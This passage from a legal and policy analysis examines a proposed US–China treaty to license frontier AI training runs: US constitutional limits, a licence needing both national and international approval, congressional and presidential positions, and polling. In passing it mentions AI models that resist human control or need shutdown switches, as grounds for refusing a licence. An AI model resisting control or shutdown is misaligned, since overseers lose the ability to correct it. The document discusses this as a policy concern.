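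A partner country would learn more about how long an American commitment would last from the implementing law than from the form of the agreement. If Congress made unlicensed training illegal, the ban would stay in force after a president left the agreement, unless the law made it depend on membership. The 2020 law that cuts hydrofluorocarbons, for example, does not depend on American membership of the Kigali Amendment. A hostile president could enforce such a law weakly, but only Congress could repeal it, and 41 senators could usually block repeal. The two forms in the table that need no vote in Congress would not produce such a law.

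The notice period is the other term a partner could rely on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an agreement that limits training, so that members could respond if a country outside it began to catch up. Four months is also about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, China would therefore have roughly enough time to prepare its own large training run, provided it already had the chips. A political commitment would not guarantee China any notice.

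Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a problem for Washington. Nevitt and Patel warn that repeated exits from climate agreements have taught allies and adversaries not to rely on American commitments. Chinese negotiators would probably respond by offering only what they could quickly take back. They could answer a political commitment with one of their own, as they did in Washington and Shenzhen, but they would have little reason to open their data centres before Congress passed a law binding American companies.

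## Constitutional limits on giving an international body power over American companies

Suppose the Senate has consented to the licensing treaty, the president has ratified it, and the international body has refused to license the Californian company's training run. The company's lawyers would ask whether the refusal has legal force in the United States, and then whether the Constitution allows Congress to give it that force. The courts have largely answered the first question. The Supreme Court has not settled the second, but rulings in 2025 and 2026 suggest how the justices might approach it.

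### A refusal is not law by itself

Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

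In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), six Supreme Court justices agreed that Texas did not have to comply with an International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgment requiring review of José Medellín's conviction and sentence, and Texas executed him that August. The duty to obey the ICJ bound the United States towards other countries, but it was not self-executing and Congress had passed no law to implement it. The UN Charter lets a country that has won a case at the ICJ complain to the Security Council, and the Supreme Court took this diplomatic remedy as evidence that American courts were not meant to enforce ICJ judgments. It also noted that Medellín's side could not name any country whose courts treated those judgments as binding. President George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to comply was not enforceable federal law either, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains.

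If the treaty said only that each government undertakes not to permit unapproved training runs, an American company could start training after a licensing body had refused it approval and still not break any American law. The president could not change that with a memorandum.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had considered a closer parallel two years earlier. The Montreal Protocol bans methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, except for uses that the treaty's members agree are critical. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, on the understanding that it would take existing stockpiles into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for permitting new production without subtracting the full stockpile.

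The D.C. Circuit held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The court gave the example of a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and reasoned that nobody would think this had changed American law. By the same reasoning, a vote by an AI treaty's council to lower a computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself bind a company in California.

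The judges added that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the Senate. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) reported that the warning attracted immediate attention. However, the court used the warning only as a reason to read the statute narrowly and did not rule on the constitutional question. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was.

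### Giving lawmaking power to foreigners

Congress would therefore have to pass a law before anyone could stop the company. The simplest version would make it a crime to start any training run that the international body had refused. The company would argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power.

The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from handing over its legislative power, but courts apply it loosely. Congress may give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices applied the same test and upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, even though the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telecommunications companies must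 pay into it.

That ruling would help an AI regulator that had to keep lowering a computing threshold. Congress had described the subsidised services as "evolving", and the justices accepted this because the statute still set criteria for the FCC to apply. Congress could let a regulator adjust the threshold if the statute specified the danger the threshold was meant to prevent. The justices also expect Congress to give more guidance when it grants a wider power, so a statute covering the country's leading AI companies would need detailed criteria.

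The FCC relied on a private company's estimates to calculate the payments, and the challengers complained that it rubber-stamped the estimates. The Supreme Court answered that they could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An American AI regulator could presumably follow an international body's advice just as closely. But if the body's refusal bound the regulator, it would no longer have the final say, and the FCC case would support the arrangement much less.

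Legal scholars were debating such arrangements long before anyone proposed licensing AI. Julian Ku, Yoo's co-author, warned in 2000 that international officials could exercise federal power without the checks that apply to federal officials. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should presume an international body's decisions have no domestic force until American institutions act on them. Courts later took a similar approach to decisions by the ICJ and under the Montreal Protocol.

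Edward Swaine replied in 2004 that the Constitution divides power to stop any one institution from gaining too much, and that international delegation spreads power out further. Hathaway's replies about consent and Congress's power to override treaties also apply, but Guzman and Landsidle's finding that large delegations are rare does not help the case for a body that would be one of the exceptions. Swaine's argument might persuade judges who worried mainly about a president with too much power, but most of the current justices worry more about officials whom the president cannot control.

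### Officials whom the president did not appoint

Refusing a licence means applying the law to one company, which is normally the executive branch's job. The Appointments Clause requires presidential nomination and Senate confirmation for the most senior federal officers. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. The Supreme Court applies the clause to people who hold continuing positions and exercise significant authority under federal law.

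Yoo used this clause against the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. He argued that foreign inspectors would exercise federal power inside American plants even though no American official had appointed them or could dismiss them. One reply is that inspectors only collect information. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed people whom the president had not appointed to investigate and report, but not to enforce the law. That reasoning would probably allow inspectors at the Texas data centre, especially if American officials escorted them and obtained any warrants. It would not cover a foreign official who decided whether the company could train its model, because that goes well beyond collecting information.

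Yoo's argument has become stronger since June 2026, when six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled a 1935 decision protecting such commissioners. Defenders of international officials can no longer cite ninety years of independent American agencies as proof that the Constitution allows regulators whom the president cannot dismiss at will. The case did not concern foreign officials, but if an American commissioner may not exercise executive power beyond the president's control, it is hard to see why a Chinese reviewer could.

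### Emergency powers and foreign affairs

A president without the votes for a new statute might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president regulate dealings in foreign-owned property, including by licence, after declaring a national emergency. President Trump used the act to impose tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it did not authorize them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

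The Supreme Court majority in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) described the powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as ways to sanction foreigners or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips does not obviously fit either description. The act might still reach foreign customers who rent American data centres, but it seems a poor basis for licensing domestic developers.

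Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. They refused to exempt tariffs merely because tariffs affect foreign affairs, but left open how the doctrine applies to other powers. The three dissenters would have recognised a foreign-affairs exception. The remaining three justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. A law that expressly required licences for training runs would avoid this dispute.

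Some justices who want stricter limits on delegation would relax them in foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh said so in the FCC case, and the Harvard Law Review's note on it, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), finds a similar signal in Justice Gorsuch's dissent. This exception is unlikely to help treaty supporters much. It exists because the president has his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs, so it favours laws that give discretion to the president, and an international council has no such powers.

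Justice Thomas argued in his tariff dissent, which no other justice joined, that Congress may delegate power over foreign commerce but not the power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. He would probably let a president restrict chip exports under an AI treaty, but he might not let even an American regulator choose the threshold above which training an AI model in Texas becomes a crime.

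### Congress's power to carry out the treaty

The company could also argue that Congress has no power to regulate the training of a model inside one state. But in *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case on migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that a valid treaty can support a law that Congress could not otherwise pass. The Court came close to reconsidering that holding in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

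Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The chemicals burned the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime, and they did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have limited either Congress's power to implement treaties or the treaty power itself.

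A licensing law could survive even if the Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty, and frontier developers buy chips from other states and sell their models nationwide. A university that trained a small model for its own research would have a somewhat better argument against the law, though the Court has let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use. *Bond* matters mainly to the drafters. If they want a low threshold to cover universities and hobbyists, the law should say so, since judges may otherwise read it as covering only large developers.

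### The company's day in court

The company could not easily sue the international body, which would probably be immune from suits over its regulatory decisions, so it would sue the American agency that enforced the refusal. A judge could check whether the body had refused and whether the agency had followed the statute, but could hardly decide whether reviewers abroad had misread the safety tests.

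Congress can limit judicial review, but barring it completely would be legally risky. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the law gave the agency's director almost complete discretion over dismissals. The Court said that denying him any court for those claims would raise a serious constitutional question. In 2024 the Court also held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must take its claims for fraud penalties to a jury, so an AI regulator might have to do the same before fining a developer for unlicensed training.

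Trade agreements with Canada and later Mexico provide a precedent for letting an international panel replace an American court. Under these agreements, panels of citizens from both countries in a dispute can review American duties on unfairly cheap or subsidised imports, and their decisions bind the American agencies. Courts dismissed challenges to this system in 1997 and 2006 without deciding whether it was constitutional. Congress had already provided that, if the courts struck the system down, the president could accept the panels' decisions on behalf of the United States. An AI statute could contain a similar fallback. But the trade panels apply American law to American agencies' decisions, whereas a licensing body would apply a treaty.

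People who wanted stricter enforcement might also sue. The environmental group in the methyl bromide case could sue because statistical models suggested that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the EPA's rule. A group that feared an unsafe AI model would struggle to produce a comparable estimate, so a court might never hear its complaint that the government had ignored a refusal.

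### Searches of data centres

A treaty cannot remove constitutional rights. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England, and a US military court convicted her under an arrangement between the two governments. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a civilian trial with a jury. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. An American company could therefore invoke the same constitutional rights against a treaty as against an ordinary law.

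The Fourth Amendment objection to searches is the easiest to meet. The amendment protects businesses as well as homes, but inspectors can get a warrant for a routine visit without suspecting an offence. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court said that workplace inspectors could get one by showing that they had chosen the workplace under a neutral plan. The law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention already uses warrants in this way.

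The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without warrants in only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, and data centres are unlikely to be added soon. Regulators might also want devices that record what the chips do throughout a training run. A warrant for a single visit would not cover such monitoring, so Congress would have to make it a condition of the licence. Officials would probably need stronger evidence to search for a suspected secret run, and that evidence might come from intelligence agencies unwilling to show it to a judge.

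### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA research data to get its pesticides approved. The Court ruled that the EPA could owe compensation for disclosing data if the law guaranteed their confidentiality when Monsanto submitted them. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the EPA might disclose them.

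An AI statute could follow that rule by telling applicants in advance who would see their training code. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) made it less certain that this would work. In that case, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that farmers received in exchange for part of their crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are not dangerous pesticides, so Congress would have to convince the courts that large AI models are more like pesticides than raisins.

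Even if the company won, it would normally receive compensation but could not stop the disclosure. The government might have to pay a great deal if Chinese officials saw the secrets behind a leading model.

A refusal by itself is less likely to count as a taking. The company's 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, but it could still use them to run existing models or train smaller ones. An order to halt a run after the company had spent most of the run's budget would give it a stronger takings claim.

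### Code and model weights as speech

Finally, the company might argue that requiring a licence to train a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged rules that required an export licence before he could publish an encryption program online. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in 1999, treating source code as speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, an appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what a program does.

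Model weights (a model's parameters) are harder to call speech than source code, because nobody reads them to learn what a programmer thinks. A developer would have a stronger free-speech claim to publish weights than to run 50,000 chips for a month to train a model, and the licensing treaty covers only training. The company could reply that the government may not single out the materials of speech for special burdens, which is why the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983.

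Courts would probably accept some restrictions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted Congress's national security reasons. A licensing law would be far more likely to be struck down if reviewers could consider the views in a model's output. For example, if a Chinese reviewer refused a company a license because of its previous model's answers about Taiwan, it would almost certainly be unconstitutional for an American official to enforce the refusal. Congress could guard against this by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, such as help with building weapons or evidence that a model resists control.

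If training counted as speech, the treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would also be hard to defend on the question of delay, because it lets the agency extend its deadline as often as it likes. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has insisted on quick decisions and quick access to a court when the government requires permission before speech.

### A licence that needs two approvals

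Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by giving the international body no role in American domestic law. Congress would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence from a US regulator, and several pending bills would create such a regulator in some form. The treaty would require the United States to withhold the licence unless the international body also agreed.

The Californian company would apply to the US regulator, which would review the run under criteria in the statute and forward the application to the international body. If the body refused, the regulator would examine its reasons and issue its own written denial, which the company could challenge in an American court. The company would therefore be obeying an American official's decision while the United States kept its promise to other governments.

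Methyl bromide exemptions worked in much the same way. American users applied to the EPA, whose biologists and economists chose which requests to support. The United States asked the treaty's members for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. After a deadlock and an extra meeting, the members approved somewhat less, and the EPA authorised that amount under American law. The D.C. Circuit left the EPA's rule in place. Congress also limited how far the treaty could tighten the rules, by tying the overall phase-out to the schedule in force on 21 October 1998. Congress could fix a minimum computing threshold in the same way, so that lowering it would require a new law.

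Congress would have to choose how tightly to bind the regulator to the international body. The table compares two versions of the licence with a treaty that makes refusals directly enforceable.

| Design | What stops the company | Main constitutional doubt | What a president who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty makes refusals law in American courts | The body's decision | Foreign officials make and apply American law | Withdraw from the treaty or ask Congress to override it |
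| A statute forbids the regulator to issue a licence unless the body agrees | The statute's ban, which only two approvals can lift | A foreign body can veto an American licence | Ask Congress to change the statute |
| A statute lets the regulator decide and lists treaty obligations among the reasons for denial | The regulator's decision | Whether the regulator used its own judgement | Order the regulator to issue the licence, and break the treaty |

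Two Supreme Court cases about neighbours' consent offer some support for the version with a binding veto. In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential streets unless most of the nearby owners consented. The city had imposed the ban, and the owners could only lift it. But in 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for poor old people, because the neighbours could refuse for selfish reasons or for no reason. A licensing body that had to follow published criteria would look more like the Chicago case. However, both cases concerned local land use, and neither involved executive power held by a foreign body.

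The version that leaves the decision to the regulator is much safer. Congress should still list treaty obligations as a reason for denial, because in 2007 the Supreme Court refused to let the EPA cite foreign policy as a reason for not regulating greenhouse gases when the statute did not mention it. A court might also find that the regulator had copied the body's refusal without considering the company's evidence, and order a new decision. The United States might then have to choose between obeying its own court and complying with the treaty. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring the body to reconsider any refusal that a national court had found defective.

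China might see the safer version as a weak promise. After the 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president could probably dismiss a regulator who refused to license a favoured company's training run, and the replacement could approve it the next day. That approval would breach the treaty, but an American court would be unlikely to stop the run on that ground alone. A binding veto would make the promise more reliable, because Congress would have to act before the run could go ahead, but it would also give the company its best constitutional argument.

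## Where the president and Congress stand on AI agreements

A licensing treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and a Congress willing to pass a statute for it. As of December 2026, President Trump rejects international oversight of AI, and Congress has passed none of the main bills on frontier models.

### Trump's objection to international oversight

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming, and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Eight days earlier, he had called the danger from AI a "hoax" on social media and written in the same post that President Xi had just announced that China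 would do nothing to stand in AI's way (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The administration had taken this position before the 2026 warnings. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

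Before Trump's speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call. These countries could conclude a treaty among themselves, but it would not cover most frontier developers.

Trump is less opposed to government control of AI than his speeches suggest. In September he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Roytburg reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. In late September the administration reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House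 group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Trump seems to object mainly to anyone but the president having this control. A fifteen-member council that could outvote Washington would be what he attacked at the UN. He might find a two-country agreement with an American veto easier to accept, and he agreed to a dialogue on AI with Xi four days after the speech. But informal control at home gives China little to rely on, because companies can legally ignore a voluntary accord and the president can relax the pressure on them at any time.

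### Democrats and an agreement with China

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump, who was due to meet Xi the next day, urging him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, and the other signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. The senators wanted the two governments to discuss monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems and technical ways to verify compliance.

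The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Cantwell's office gave the pause less prominence. The passages of the letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* concern standards and verification, not the pause.

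A request to consider a pause does not commit anyone to vote for one, and a "formal agreement" need not be a treaty. Jon Ossoff of Georgia has been more specific, calling for an AI treaty. Three House Democrats led 26 members of their party in a similar appeal for diplomacy (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026), but representatives do not vote on treaties.

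Democratic support for a treaty is also an assumption. Of the 47 senators in the party's caucus in September, 30 did not sign the letter, though some may not have been asked. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, was meanwhile pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator can consistently want both a treaty and these restrictions, since a shortage of chips might give Beijing a reason to bargain. But the shortage might equally convince Beijing that Washington wanted to keep China behind, and that any treaty would serve the same purpose.

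Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence. Their bill sets prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill is closer to the MIRI drafts than to a licensing treaty. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so a company might not discover that it had committed the crime until training was finished.

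### Republicans who disagree with the president

More than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the broadcaster MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AI systems becoming something like an independent species. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was real, but he wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to later put some of them into law.

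Others think the alarm is overblown or self-serving. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismiss the warnings because they distrust the large AI companies that issue them. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could choose to slow down on their own, but that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

Two Republican senators have sponsored binding rules on AI in the current Congress. Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, under which the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for dangers that include loss of control. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require the model to pass the tests. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional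 leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a shutdown switch. He tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and instead proposed a committee to study superintelligence, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

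Paul's objection is no evidence of how many senators support the bill. A computing threshold could address his practical worry, because medical software needs far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Kennedy would leave the companies in control of the switch and give the federal government no power to use it, which is far short of letting an international body order a halt.

The position of Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, is less clear. He blocked a bill to create an AI safety board, but he has been negotiating a broader AI bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.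 By the end of the month, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, will probably succeed Cruz as chair. She opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and wants independent testing. She would be well placed to advance a stronger bill, though it might appeal to fewer Republicans.

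### Whether the pending bills could implement a treaty

The three most ambitious proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would have required large developers to publish their safety plans and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Her revised version drops the override and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both her revised bill and Schiff's rely on independent organisations to check the companies' work.

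The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

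For a treaty, it matters whether a bill controls training or only what happens afterwards. Under the MONITOR Act, the Californian company could train its model before applying for a licence. If the regulator refused, the company could not release the model, but someone could still steal it, or it could cause harm inside the company. A licensing treaty is meant to prevent that by stopping the training run before it starts.

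The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Computation is an input, so CAISI could perhaps hold a company below 10²⁵ FLOP. It is less clear whether CAISI could approve or refuse individual runs.

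| Proposal | Republican sponsor | What it controls | What a licensing treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None | Dangerous models, which the government could block | Binding standards and a licence for training |
| MONITOR Act | None | Release of advanced models | A licence for training |
| SAFE AI Act | Maloy, in the House | Use of models, growth in capabilities and inputs to development | A clear power to refuse a single training run |
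| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Hawley | Deployment without federal testing | A power to refuse, and a licence for training |

Any of these bills would also need sections on treaty obligations, foreign inspectors and what the regulator could share with the international body. Adding these sections to a working American licensing law would be easier than creating the whole system at once. Senators could then argue, as Capito did for the Kigali Amendment, that the treaty gives regulators no new powers.

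Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, the delayed measures would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

Trump could also veto any of these bills. Democrats will control both houses from January, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor, and four Republican senators would normally be enough to end debate. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so as long as Trump opposes regulation, passing a domestic law first would take as many Republican senators as ratifying a treaty.

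### The case against an AI treaty, and China

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, set out the fullest case against AI treaties in the online journal Lawfare. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, start from the American lead in AI, which they consider an important part of national security. They argue that a binding agreement would endanger that lead for three main reasons:

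- Countries cannot agree on what makes an AI system "safe" or "aligned" with human values. People disagree even within one country, and foreign governments might press the United States to give up some of its protection for free speech.
- Inspectors could not check compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, and treaties about them have a clear goal, whereas the cost of training a model keeps falling. Verification would require deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would refuse.
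- Authoritarian governments break their promises when their security is at stake. They would use a period of American restraint to catch up or race ahead.

McBride and Thierer support talks with other governments, but think it would be foolish for the United States to bind itself.

The disagreement about values matters less to a licensing treaty than to the Council of Europe convention, one of their main examples. Washington and Beijing need not agree about free speech to forbid training runs above a certain size or to refuse a license to a model that helps people build biological weapons. They would still have to agree on which test results were bad enough to justify refusal, and the Californian company's application could fail if they disagreed.

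Their point about access is stronger. An American developer might accept a government evaluator in its offices but still refuse to show the same code to a Chinese one. A treaty could limit inspectors to, say, counting chips and measuring computation, but they would then learn less about how dangerous a model was.

Authoritarian countries sometimes comply with agreements, so the claim that agreements will never bind them is too sweeping. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while Americans watched. But it cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and the United States later accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty too. Moscow's record suggests that authoritarian governments may keep an agreement while inspectors can check compliance and the terms still serve their interests.

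The usual reply to McBride and Thierer is that only an agreement can bind China. An American statute has no force in a Chinese data centre, and chip controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot make them test their models. The 17 senators made a version of this argument, citing the verified arms agreements that Washington reached with Moscow despite their rivalry. They also wanted Congress to strengthen American safeguards without waiting for China.

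Republicans such as Johnson oppose a moratorium because China would gain from it. That is a good reason to reject a limit on American companies alone, but it would be much weaker if both countries had to stop at the same threshold and inspectors could detect a large hidden training run. This argument does not show that China would sign, or that inspectors would catch it cheating.

The remaining disagreement is over where the danger lies. A senator who mainly fears a Chinese victory in AI would see a shared limit as a bad deal while American companies are ahead. That lead would do little to reassure a senator who fears that any developer might lose control of a model, because the accident could happen in the United States.

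### Counting possible Republican votes

No Republican senator has publicly backed a binding international agreement on AI, judging by the September letters, the pending bills and the senators' own statements. All 17 who signed Van Hollen's letter were Democrats.

More Republicans have backed binding domestic rules. Besides Hawley and Kennedy, Jerry Moran of Kansas co-sponsored a December 2024 bill that would have created a federal office to review the most powerful models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Thune, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia sponsored a milder bill in 2023 that would have required companies to report on and certify high-risk AI systems. The table leaves out senators who have supported only narrower rules, such as those on chatbots for children.

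| Position on domestic AI rules | Republican senators | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored binding rules aimed at the most powerful models | Hawley, Kennedy, Moran | 3 |
| Sponsored milder duties for high-risk AI systems | Thune, Wicker, Capito | 6 |
| Negotiating a bill, with no agreed text | Cruz | 7 |
| Rejects Trump's view of the risk, without sponsoring a bill | Cramer | 8 |

Tillis would be the ninth senator in the table, but he is retiring, and Democrats won his seat in November, as Stanton and Bickerton report in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (2026). Even if all eight senators in the table and every Democrat supported a licensing treaty, it would have 64 votes, three short of the 67 required.

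It is unlikely that all eight would. Hawley has done more than any other Republican senator to bring frontier developers under federal control, but in 2022 he cast the only vote against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. He argued then that the United States should concentrate on China, so he might view a treaty differently if it put inspectors in Chinese data centres. Moran withdrew his support for the disability convention when the campaign against it grew. Cruz would be among the hardest to persuade, since he has resisted even a domestic safety board.

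Kennedy is perhaps the most promising of the eight. He helped write the 2020 law that cut hydrofluorocarbons and then supported the Kigali Amendment, so he has already backed a treaty after a domestic law on the same subject. But Louisiana's chemical manufacturers wanted that treaty, and his shutdown bill deliberately leaves control with the AI companies.

These numbers date from a period when Republican senators had to contradict their own president to support any regulation. If Trump negotiated an agreement with Xi and asked the Senate for its consent, some Republicans who have said nothing about AI would probably vote for it. A Democratic president who took office in 2029 could not count on that support, and would have to win over eleven Republicans in a Senate that the 2028 elections will have changed again.

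## What voters and AI companies want, and how much it counts

No Republican senator has yet endorsed a binding AI agreement. Voters or AI companies might change that. Most Americans are worried about AI, and the heads of two leading companies have asked governments to agree on safety standards, but there is little evidence that voters or companies want an international body that could block a training run.

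### Support for rules at home

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. None of these questions was about an agreement with other countries.

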